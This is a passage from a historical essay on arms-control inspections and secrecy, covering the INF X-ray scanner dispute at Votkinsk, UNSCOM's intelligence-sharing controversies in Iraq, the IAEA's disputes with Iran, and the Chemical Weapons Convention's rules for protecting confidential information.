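Under the memorandum, if the Americans could not repair a broken scanner within four hours, a railcar could leave without a scan, unless the host or some outside event had caused the fault. It had no such rule for a scanner that one side considered ready and the other did not, and the railcar stayed for eight days.

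On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar away and that more would follow without scans. According to the official history, whose account the Federation of American Scientists also carries, Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights, had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened. Soviet staff opened it. Lifflander remembers shining a flashlight along the missile and seeing three stages, which suggested it was an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more missiles left the same day after manual inspections but without scans. The official history does not mention anyone opening their canisters, and measurements from outside could not have identified the missiles.

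Secretary of State James Baker protested to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days examining the machine and its procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns, and by the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles as they left the plant.

The official history describes these changes only as "technical and operational steps" and adds that they did not affect CargoScan's ability to work within the memorandum's limits. The window and pixel sizes therefore probably stayed the same. The changes most likely concerned the subjects Soviet officials had raised in February: how the two sides ran the machine, kept its data and protected people from its beam.

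The two American accounts agree on the main events but differ in tone. Harahan relies on American records, including Peterson's report of 10 March and a 1991 report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, and calls the Soviet action extremely serious. Lifflander says the Americans classed it as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. He also corrects a newspaper column's claim that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on American technicians. He writes that the two soldiers with each missile carried rifles and never pointed them at anyone. During the wait, the soldiers put their rifles on the floor while the men threw a foam football around.

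His memoir was written to remind later leaders of what cooperation had achieved, and it may make the episode sound friendlier than it was. Still, it helps put the three missiles in proportion. By then, missiles had been leaving Votkinsk unscanned for about twenty months, checked only by occasionally opening a canister. Three more added little to the risk that the Soviet Union was hiding SS-20s. Washington was alarmed instead because Soviet officials had overridden an inspection right that it thought the treaty had already given it.

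### What the Soviet side wanted to protect

In public and in negotiations, Soviet officials objected on grounds of procedure and safety. Lifflander adds that they worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and whether the X-rays might reveal details of its design.

The memorandum's figures make damage to the fuel unlikely. The source could deliver at most 780 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a minute at one metre, but the railcar had to be at least three metres away, where the beam would be about a ninth as strong. The beam was less than two centimetres wide, so at the planned speed it would cross any one spot in about a tenth of a second and deliver a little over a tenth of a rad. A hospital CT scan commonly gives a patient several times as much. Worry about safety procedures is more plausible, because a railcar that got stuck with the beam on would have received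 nearly 90 rads a minute, but Soviet negotiators had accepted all these figures ten weeks earlier.

They had also accepted the window, and if the machine stayed within it, there was little in the image to fear. But the complaint about magnetic tape suggests that they were not sure it would. The memorandum provided for permanent storage of the images at the gate, with two signed paper copies of each. Unlike a signed print, which shows a fixed picture, a tape holds data that an analyst can copy, enhance and study for years. The rule on erasing stray images also depended on the Soviet side knowing every place where the computers had stored the data. For a host worried about leaks, tape storage was probably the most important item on the list.

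The events of 9 March also suggest that the Soviet staff were protecting what was inside the missile's casing rather than hiding an SS-20. They refused the X-ray but opened the canister, which exposed only the missile's exterior and gave the inspectors better evidence about that missile than they'd have had from outside. If the railcar had held an SS-20, opening the canister would have been riskier than allowing the X-ray.

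Lifflander writes that the Soviet Defence Ministry had by then fined the factory $27,000 for late deliveries. Soviet officials asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help to pay. The fines gave the managers a reason to push the railcar out on 9 March, but they do not explain the refusal on 1 March, since agreeing to a scan would have got the missile out sooner.

A later dispute at the same gate makes fear for design secrets more plausible. On 25 December 1993, Russia sent out what it declared to be a training model of a new intercontinental missile and refused to let American inspectors use all the existing procedures on it. Schneider (2014), in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, quotes State Department reports on the case. The United States concluded that Russia had not complied with several provisions of the treaty. The dispute ended with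 "selective imaging" replacing the right to image the canister's contents.

Schneider, a strong critic of Russia's treaty record, regards this as an amendment to the treaty that the Senate never approved. But the 1989 memorandum had already narrowed the right to image an SS-25, and its window was set to fit that missile's second stage. The new missile therefore needed a different window, and Russia also wanted to protect its design. If the training model carried no live fuel, as is usual, danger to the fuel cannot have been the reason for refusing.

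This evidence does not prove what Soviet officials were thinking in March 1990, and both detailed accounts of the standoff come from the American side. Most likely, the officials had formally accepted the window but did not yet trust that the machine would stay within it. That would also explain how experts could settle in five days a dispute that had reached the two foreign ministers.

### Tape measures in Utah

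The Soviet Union had inspectors at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which until 1987 had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the American missiles the treaty banned. Their equipment was much simpler than the Americans' at Votkinsk. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and four at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner linked to a computer, while the Soviet inspectors used a long pole with black and white stripes.

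Under the memorandum, Soviet inspectors at Magna could look at and measure every missile stage leaving the plant that was at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. If a stage was in a shipping container, the Americans had to open the container. The Soviet side did not install an X-ray machine under this arrangement, but either government could end it by giving notice. The Soviet side could then install an imaging system with a resolution no finer than 10 millimetres, somewhat coarser than CargoScan's.

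This was possible because the inspectors at Magna had an easier task. The United States was not building a permitted missile that resembled a banned one from the outside, and had offered Magna mainly so that both countries would have a plant under watch. Inspectors could recognise a Pershing II stage with a tape measure. Looking at a stage also revealed nothing about its interior, which mattered because Hercules's works in the area made motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman missiles too. The memorandum does not record which side preferred to do without X-rays, and cost may have mattered as much as secrecy.

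Even at Magna, the inspectors did not see everything. Trucks carrying explosives such as nitroglycerin could drive through the gate without stopping if the plant gave 30 minutes' notice and the inspectors had already had one chance to measure that type of truck.

### Counting neutrons at missile bases

American inspectors faced the SS-25 problem again at Soviet missile bases. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and the United States worried that the canisters on the new launchers might contain the old missile. Unlike missiles leaving the factory, those at the bases had their warheads on. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so the two gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. Inspectors could therefore tell them apart without looking inside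 the missile.

They first needed measurements of known missiles. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. The memorandum called for measuring two missiles of each type, which the Americans would choose from nine that the Soviet side presented. Soviet staff took the readings at up to 97 points around each canister while the Americans watched. The Americans then picked one canister of each type to be opened, to confirm that it held the expected missile. The averaged readings became the benchmark.

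On a later inspection, the team measured each canister at up to 14 points. The missile passed if every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark for the same point. For example, if the benchmark at one point were 100 counts, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass. Three warheads that together produced 250 counts would fail, as would an SS-20 with its warheads removed, since its reading would be close to zero. After a failure, the host had to open the canister. Even if every missile passed, the inspectors could choose one canister for the host to open.

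This method had no electronic barrier. The inspectors saw the counts and kept a copy, so they learned something about the radiation from Soviet warheads. What they could learn was limited because the detectors counted neutrons without measuring their energies, the inspectors measured at only a few points, and the wide tolerance made precise readings unnecessary. The fullest set of measurements came from the benchmark visits, which the two sides had to make only once.

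The memorandum also set out a better way to certify a foreign device than the one used for CargoScan. Before the benchmark measurements, the Americans were to bring three identical neutron detectors into the Soviet Union, and the Soviet side would choose one to buy. It then had 30 days to study the device before deciding whether to allow such detectors on inspections. The other two stayed in the Americans' tamper-proof containers, inside a store that neither side could open alone. Because the Americans could not know which detector the Soviet side would choose, hiding a spying device in any of them would have been risky. Bringing three copies of CargoScan would hardly have been practical, because it filled a building.

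## Inspections in Iraq and the charge of spying, 1991 to 1999

Iraq had much less say over its inspections than the Soviet Union, which had helped write the rules for Votkinsk and could examine the Americans' equipment. After losing the Gulf War to a US-led coalition, Iraq accepted inspection in April 1991 as a term of the ceasefire. UN Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would stay in force until it did.

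The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, dealt with the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. Jacobs (1999), a former inspector, points out in *UNSCOM* that no international arms control agency had ever tried to disarm a country against its will.

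### Borrowed staff and borrowed intelligence

The Security Council expected Iraq to declare its weapons so that inspectors could tag and destroy them, but Iraq hid many of them. In 1991 inspectors watching a military base from a water tower saw trucks slipping out of the back gate. They chased the trucks and photographed the load, which turned out to be calutrons, large magnets for enriching uranium, according to the American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (Frontline, 1999). That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its weapons, and it later said it had no documents to prove the destruction. *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000) describes the result as a trap in which UNSCOM had to account for every weapon, including those that no longer existed.

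UNSCOM needed intelligence to find hidden weapons but had no intelligence service of its own. The United States lent it a U-2, the type of spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down in 1960, and supplied satellite photographs. Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reported that 40 or more other countries had also contributed, and that Russia's experts included a senior KGB officer. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in 1991 and later led its investigation of Iraqi concealment, said UNSCOM had little choice, because the people who interpret U-2 photographs for a living work for governments, usually in intelligence.

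UNSCOM's main safeguard against spying by its inspectors was a contract. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that inspectors promised never to reveal their findings to their own governments or the public. This was a lot to ask of intelligence officers on loan, who would eventually return to their own agencies. David Kay, who led some of the early nuclear inspections, told Frontline that relying on such people was "always a bargain with the devil", because the agencies would sooner or later use the access for their own work.

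UNSCOM also had to give something in return for some of the help. Ritter was dissatisfied with the CIA's analysis of the U-2 photographs, so he took them to Israel with American permission. Israeli analysts often knew who worked in a building or what had gone in and out. In exchange, the Israelis saw detailed American pictures of Iraq, which had fired missiles at their cities in 1991. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, had approved the arrangement. Ritter regarded it as lawful inspection work, though an Iraqi officer would reasonably have called it spying.

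### Listening to the security services

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. Saddam had given the task of hiding them to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected him, and UNSCOM decided to listen to their radio communications.

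The fullest account of what followed is Lippman and Gellman's *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999), a Washington Post article based on interviews with American and UN officials. Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders, and Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and recorded coded radio traffic, and couriers took the recordings to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. Some messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were on their way, or told staff to hide material. Decoding took too long for the inspectors to act on these messages, but they learned how the concealment worked.

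UNSCOM's leaders knew they would also pick up other secrets. Ekeus said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam. Ritter told Lynch that his team knew a great deal about presidential security, but that when it came across anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". Nobody outside the team could check whether it did, and the British and Israeli analysts who helped interpret the recordings had presumably heard the same conversations.

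In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and replaced the portable scanners with automated devices that sent intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. According to Time, agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and installed the devices inside ordinary-looking objects. American officials who described the change said Ekeus and his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, had feared for any inspector the Iraqis caught with a scanner. Time also reported that the British were tired of going through thousands of hours of talk, 99% of it useless. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out because it wanted all the intelligence for itself.

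Washington would now show the intelligence from the intercepts only to Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The Israelis had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones. American officials admitted to Lippman and Gellman that they kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam, although they said it had proved of little value. They insisted that UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work. Ritter said that UNSCOM had received no briefings by the time he resigned in August 1998. Officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. UNSCOM could not check whether anything relevant had been withheld, because only the Americans held the raw intercepts. Some UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the material at NSA headquarters.

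Ritter had a grievance, since the FBI was investigating him over his dealings with Israel. But American officials confirmed the most important point, that the United States had used UNSCOM's access to collect intelligence and had kept part of it. They had denied this until January 1999, when they changed their position after reports in the Washington Post and the Boston Globe. They argued that UN resolutions called on member states to help UNSCOM and that any extra intelligence was a by-product.

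The State Department's denial was narrower than it sounded. Its spokesman said that the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noted that this left open whether information collected for one purpose had served another. Butler's denial was broader: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not." He also told Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed over the interception to the Americans, which is hard to reconcile with what American officials told the Post two days later.

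### The antennas in the camera system

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported a separate operation, which UNSCOM's leaders said they had known nothing about. It involved cameras that UNSCOM had installed in Iraqi factories to watch for banned work. At first the cameras recorded onto tapes that someone had to drive out to collect. UNSCOM wanted to watch the pictures live from Baghdad, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relays to carry the signal.

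Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for the Post, told Frontline that the American technicians who installed the relays were covert operatives who hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave communications. The technicians installed the equipment in 1996, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, and the antennas intercepted traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* mentions infantry and armoured forces in the field among those units. Gellman said that most of what the Americans learned had nothing to do with banned weapons, and that the operation was a betrayal from UNSCOM's point of view.

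The American government confirmed the radio interception but never confirmed this account. A White House spokesman would not discuss whether the United States had kept UNSCOM uninformed, and said that everything it did was to support UNSCOM's work. The report therefore rests on documents and unnamed American officials. Ritter's evidence is consistent with the report but does not prove it. In an interview on Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, he recalled finding activity in Iraq that he believed was unauthorised American intelligence work. When he raised it with Duelfer, he was told to stop investigating or face trouble with the FBI. Ritter put his concerns in a memorandum but did not take them to Ekeus because, he said, he was "American, above all else". He would not say whether this was the operation Gellman had described, and admitted that he might have been wrong.

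Ekeus called the operation "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler told a New York audience that the charge was serious for arms control in general, and said, "Did someone piggyback on us for their own purposes? I don't know" (*US-UK Air Attacks Against Iraq Continue as UN Reviews Policy*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). Gellman's account is probably right, because the White House chose not to deny it. If so, UNSCOM's own chairmen could not have told the Iraqis what its equipment did. At the Soviet missile bases, the Soviets could pick one of three identical neutron detectors and study it for a month. Iraq had no such chance to examine the relays, and UNSCOM apparently didn't take them apart either.

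Ritter also raised the possibility that the inspections were linked to a failed coup. In June 1996, the United States was backing a plot against Saddam that relied on Special Republican Guard units. That month, an UNSCOM team was demanding entry to Special Republican Guard sites, and nine of its members came from the CIA's covert action branch. An Iraqi told Ritter that the plotters were using the inspectors. Ritter denied it at the time and later said he had no direct evidence. The coincidence is weak evidence that the inspection served the coup.

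### The targets of December 1998

On 16 December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its staff after Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The same day the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. The defence analyst William Arkin got the list of 100 targets and discussed it with almost a dozen officers and analysts. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), he counted 13 targets connected with chemical and biological weapons or missiles, 35 with air defence, and three bases that might have supported another invasion of Kuwait. The other 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of Saddam's guards.

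Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis of the folders that pilots and missile crews used. Ritter made a similar claim about the Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit. Citing a photograph the Pentagon had shown, he said the bombs had hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and that only his inspection team had known those locations. Butler strongly doubted this, because the United States had many other sources and would hardly rely on one for something as serious as targeting.

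Butler's objection gives reason to doubt Ritter's certainty, since Ritter could not know everything the Pentagon had learned from satellites, defectors and intercepts. But it doesn't show that UNSCOM's information went unused. American officials conceded to Time that the devices installed in 1998 had picked up details about possible bombing targets. One asked, about hearing something interesting, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" Another said that the intelligence "helped us only moderately".

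Arkin's list provides stronger evidence than the photograph of Tikrit. He found that the coalition had struck only two installations connected with Saddam's protection in the 1991 war. In 1998 such sites made up a fifth of the targets, and some had been unknown in 1991. UNSCOM had been investigating the organisations that protected him in the years between. The United States had also been watching them by other means, so the list can't show how much of the targeting information came from inspectors. Some very likely did, but nobody outside the American government can say whether any target depended on information from inspectors.

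UNSCOM's cameras monitored the missile factories, and its inspectors had catalogued individual machines that Iraq could not easily replace. The inspectors were supposed to collect this information, but military planners could also use it to choose bombing targets, without needing a secret antenna. The contract that inspectors signed could not solve this problem, because UNSCOM reported to the Security Council, where the countries that bombed Iraq had permanent seats.

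### Whether weapons and regime could be separated

The United States argued that Iraq had brought the spying on itself. As Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* summarised the argument, the same institutions guarded the illicit weapons and the regime, so nobody could investigate the weapons without learning about the regime. Khidir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, supported this in Frontline's *Who killed UNSCOM?*. He said that only the people around Saddam knew where the weapons were, so the inspectors had to go to those people and would naturally learn other secrets. Butler and Ritter said much the same.

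On these facts, Iraq is an extreme case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. In early 1998, Iraq and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed to limit where inspectors could go at some sensitive sites. Such limits would not have solved the problem of intercepted radio conversations, because a single conversation might mention both a hidden document and where Saddam was going to sleep.

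The defence against the spying charge is strongest on why UNSCOM listened to Iraqi radio traffic at all. Kamel had said that the men who guarded Saddam also hid the material, and UNSCOM confirmed this when it heard orders to hide material being given over the guards' radios. Saddam could have avoided this overlap by giving the concealment work to others, but dictators usually entrust important secrets to their bodyguards.

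The argument that an analyst must hear everything is a much weaker defence of what happened to the recordings, because someone can still sort them afterwards, keeping the orders to hide weapons and destroying the rest. Ritter said his team tried to do this. After March 1998, the United States instead kept everything and decided what UNSCOM could have. UNSCOM had no trustworthy party to decode the traffic. Only a few national agencies could do it, and those willing to help belonged to Iraq's enemies. That explains why UNSCOM accepted the arrangement, but the United States chose to keep the material unrelated to weapons.

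The overlap does not justify the hidden antennas. The commanders of ordinary infantry and tank units were not hiding the weapons, and according to Gellman, most of the information was not about the weapons.

UNSCOM may also have gained little from pursuing the security services. In September 1997 the inspector Diane Seaman seized two briefcases from Special Security Organization men at a food laboratory. The papers inside mentioned a "biological activity" staff and a bacterium that Iraq had once made into a weapon. Frontline presented them as the first hard evidence that the organisation was developing biological weapons. UNSCOM tried to follow up by visiting the organisation's offices at night, and Iraqi guards pointed guns at Ritter. But Ritter wrote in 2000 that the staff tested food for Saddam and other leaders, "nothing more". He added that inspections of presidential and security sites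 had produced little of use for disarmament, while cameras and routine visits to factories had given good assurance that Iraq was not rebuilding its programmes.

Ritter's testimony should be read with some care because his position changed. In September 1998 he told the Senate that Iraq was not disarmed and remained an "ugly threat", but by 2000 he was arguing for an easier standard that Iraq could meet. His later view has held up better. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators searched Iraq freely and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. For most of this period, therefore, the guards were protecting Saddam and had far less to hide than UNSCOM supposed. Years of false Iraqi declarations gave the inspectors good reason for suspicion, but some of the secrecy they took for concealment was probably meant to keep Saddam alive.

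The American government wanted Saddam gone, which made his fear of inspectors more reasonable. The 1996 coup plot was one sign of this. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that sanctions should continue even if Iraq disarmed, and in 1998 Congress passed a law in support of removing him. If Saddam had cooperated fully, he would have exposed his bodyguards to a government that had told him he would get nothing in return.

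### What changed under UNMOVIC

The spying was only one reason UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Kay blamed Iraq's refusal to comply and then the split in the Security Council, where Russia, France and China wanted to ease the pressure. Gellman thought the rival aims of the governments behind UNSCOM had weakened it from within. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, described how the eavesdropping made the split in the Council worse, since only a handful of Americans, British, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to the system adopted in March 1998. A former CIA official told him that letting in the French, Chinese or Russians "would kill it".

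According to Springer, a panel under the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring serve only the Council's resolutions. The panel also thought future inspections should be, if anything, more intrusive. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

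UNMOVIC hired and paid its own inspectors. Blix still let governments tell UNMOVIC where to look, but he insisted that it would not report back to them in exchange. This ruled out deals like the one with Israel over the U-2 photographs. UNMOVIC also had to do without some of the help that UNSCOM had received, because intelligence services prefer to share secrets when they get something back or can control how others use the secrets.

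The reforms dealt better with divided loyalty than with other kinds of leak. People employed directly by the UN could still spy. The IAEA already employed its own inspectors, and Hamza told Frontline that Iraq had two informers among them. Having UN technicians install the camera relays would have made it harder to plant hidden antennas, but the technicians would still have needed to search equipment that came from elsewhere. UNMOVIC also could not prevent a government from using its reports to plan an air campaign.

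Iraq at first dismissed UNMOVIC as UNSCOM under a new name and kept it out. Inspectors returned only in November 2002, as American forces gathered nearby. Within weeks Saddam accused them of intelligence work, and in early 2003 they began using American U-2 flights, like UNSCOM before them. They left in March, just before the invasion. The period was too short and unusual to test whether a one-way flow of intelligence to inspectors could have earned a host's trust.

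### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran made similar charges against the IAEA in 2025. In June Iranian media published what they said were captured Israeli documents. These supposedly showed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated, and that its director general, Rafael Grossi, had worked closely with Israeli officials. The material came through Iran's own intelligence service, and outsiders had no originals to examine, so it is weak evidence. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and Iranian officials accused Grossi of providing the pretext. Grossi replied that the decision to attack was political and had nothing to do with the agency's findings, and that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation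 with the agency.

Iran had declared its main enrichment plants to the IAEA, and their locations had been public for years, so Israel and the United States, which joined the attack, did not need a leak to find them. But as in Iraq, a government had opened sites to inspectors and then seen foreign aircraft bomb them. This gives Iran a reason to fear openness even if the IAEA kept Iran's information confidential, and a respectable excuse for hiding what remains of its enriched uranium.

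Inspectors have had no access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since that war, and a new war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged more of them, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). An interim deal between the United States and Iran seemed to offer a way to restore access, but the parties disagreed about its terms. Grossi said that it provided for inspections, while Iran's deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to allow any, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), a Reuters report from late June. Tehran maintained that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported. On 30 June Iran said access was still "blocked" and criticised Grossi again, according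 to Europa Press' *Irán asegura que el acceso a instalaciones nucleares para la OIEA sigue* (2026). In October Grossi was still asking for access, this time at the Security Council, and called it Iran's "legal obligation".

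## Protecting company secrets under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, governments agreed to inspections on their own territory and negotiated the rules in advance, unlike in Iraq, where the UN imposed inspections after a war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends the inspectors. Many of the sites they visit are commercial plants, whose secrets belong to companies that are not parties to the treaty.

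### Why the ban reaches private plants

Factories that make ordinary products can also make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Gerhard Schrader, a German industrial chemist, discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics and pesticides. If the Chemical Weapons Convention covered only military arsenals, a government could make its weapons in a commercial plant.

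The Convention therefore groups chemicals into three schedules by their relevance to weapons and the extent of their legitimate uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 3 includes chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in huge quantities, and Schedule 2 falls between them. Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some have equipment that could switch to making weapons.

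On a routine visit, inspectors need to know whether the plant's declaration is accurate and whether the plant is making a listed chemical it has not declared. To find out, they walk through the plant, look at equipment and read records. The order of the tanks and pipes can show a chemist how a process works. A label on a drum may identify the catalyst that speeds up the reaction, and the company may have spent years finding it. Delivery papers list customers, and production logs show volumes, from which a competitor could estimate costs. The inspector may come from a country whose companies sell the same product.

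### What industry wanted from the negotiations

Chemical companies helped shape the treaty. In September 1989, officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra to discuss it. The American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised US negotiators and later urged the Senate to approve the treaty. Companies supported it because they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and because companies in countries that did not join would face restrictions on trade in listed chemicals. In return, they wanted limits on what inspectors could see, copy and take away.

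From the late 1980s, governments tried out the proposed inspections in their own chemical plants. They broadly found that inspectors could check a plant without learning its most valuable secrets if the company had prepared and the two sides had agreed which records and areas mattered. Britain also practised challenge inspections, which are held at short notice when cheating is suspected, at some of its military sites, and concluded that it could protect secrets there too. These tests were fairly undemanding, because the inspectors usually worked for the host's own government and nobody was trying to hide a weapons programme from them or steal a process.

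American policy followed much the same course as in the INF talks. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of suspect sites with no right of refusal, and in 1991 it backed a weaker version that gave the host more control. In a 1993 study requested by the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) judged that the treaty involved an "unavoidable tradeoff" between gathering enough information and protecting trade secrets. It thought companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing.

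### The Confidentiality Annex

The negotiators put most of the protection for secrets into the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex. It binds governments as fully as the treaty's main articles, and it covers military as well as civilian sites.

The first part of the Convention's Confidentiality Annex covers the handling of information. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs, and its staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General thinks its disclosure could do damage. The OPCW has three levels of classification, and its *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) explains that the level depends partly on how much disclosure could hurt a state, a company or an individual, and partly on how much it could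 help someone else. Details of a new catalyst might therefore deserve strong protection even if disclosing them would do the host country as a whole little harm.

The annex also limits what leaves the plant. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one site may stay there under lock and key. Where possible, OPCW staff must store data in a form that does not directly identify the plant. However, the OPCW routinely gives member states one another's declarations, so that each can judge whether the others are complying. A company's information may therefore reach governments whose security the company cannot check. Those governments must respect the classification and, if asked, explain how they handle the material, but the annex does not provide for inspections of how they store it.

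The second part covers staff. Each job description must specify what confidential information the person may see. Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires, and must not record information they come across that is unrelated to compliance. They sign individual secrecy agreements that run for five years after their employment ends. Most OPCW staff can serve no more than seven years, so people who know the inside of many plants regularly return to the job market. Five years may be long enough to protect a production plan, but a good process can stay valuable for decades. Once the agreement expires, a company depends on the annex's general duty to keep secrets after leaving, which has no end date.

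The third part covers inspections. The host may protect whatever it likes during an inspection as long as it still demonstrates compliance. It can tell inspectors which equipment, papers or areas are sensitive and irrelevant to their task. For some plants, the OPCW and the host government agree beforehand which areas inspectors may enter, how they will take samples and which records they may read. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

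The fourth part sets out what happens after a leak. The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach or if there are sufficient signs of one. He or she can discipline staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. But under the annex the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose valuable process was leaked could not expect compensation from the organisation.

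Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to a Confidentiality Commission. The commission can also hear disputes between two states if both choose it, and cases that the member states' annual conference refers to it, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). A company would need a government to take up its complaint. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five regional groups, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Current members come from China, Iran, Russia and Britain, among other countries. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, keeps the commission's records because the commission feared that OPCW staff would appear to have a conflict of interest in disputes involving the OPCW.

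### Managed access in a challenge inspection

Inspectors make routine visits only to plants that governments have declared. If one member state suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. A host is most likely to have secrets unrelated to chemistry at the site of a challenge inspection, which might be a missile factory or an intelligence headquarters.

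The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to give "the greatest degree of access" but allows it to take measures to protect national security. The host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see in each place. This is called managed access, and Kennedy had anticipated it in his 1963 offer to Khrushchev. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and turn off instruments that show data. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may let only one inspector into an area.

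A host that was violating the treaty could also use each of these measures to hide it. The treaty therefore requires the host to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it has covered or closed is not part of the suspected violation. For example, it might lift one corner of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host and the inspectors may disagree about what is reasonable, and the inspectors cannot force their way in. But they can report that the host hid something and offered no good alternative, which would itself be evidence.

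The treaty also avoids some of the weaknesses that made UNSCOM useful to spies. Nobody from the accusing country or the host country can serve on the inspection team, though the accuser can send an observer. Inspectors may not keep collected material that turns out to be irrelevant, whereas the United States kept all of UNSCOM's radio intercepts.

### An imagined visit to a pesticide plant

Suppose a government suspects that a neighbour is making nerve agent in one building of a pesticide plant. The plant makes a phosphorus-based insecticide and has never had to declare a scheduled chemical. Its owner wants to keep a new catalyst and a list of foreign customers secret. The details and numbers are invented, but the time limits come from the treaty.

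The host government learns the location at 6 a.m. on Monday, and the inspectors land at 6 p.m. that day. By 6 a.m. on Tuesday the host must begin recording the vehicles that leave the plant. It objects to the accuser's boundary and proposes a wider one, but must still bring the team to the site by 6 a.m. on Wednesday. The two sides may then argue about the boundary for three more days, but the inspectors must get inside by 6 a.m. on Saturday, five days after the first notice.

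The plant thus has up to 24 hours before anyone has to record its traffic. Once the inspectors arrive, they can watch the exits and inspect lorries, subject to managed access, but they may not search departing workers or their private cars, so a worker could take home a notebook or a small flask. Removing a contaminated reactor would be much harder. While the inspectors wait to enter, they can also take soil, air and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary.

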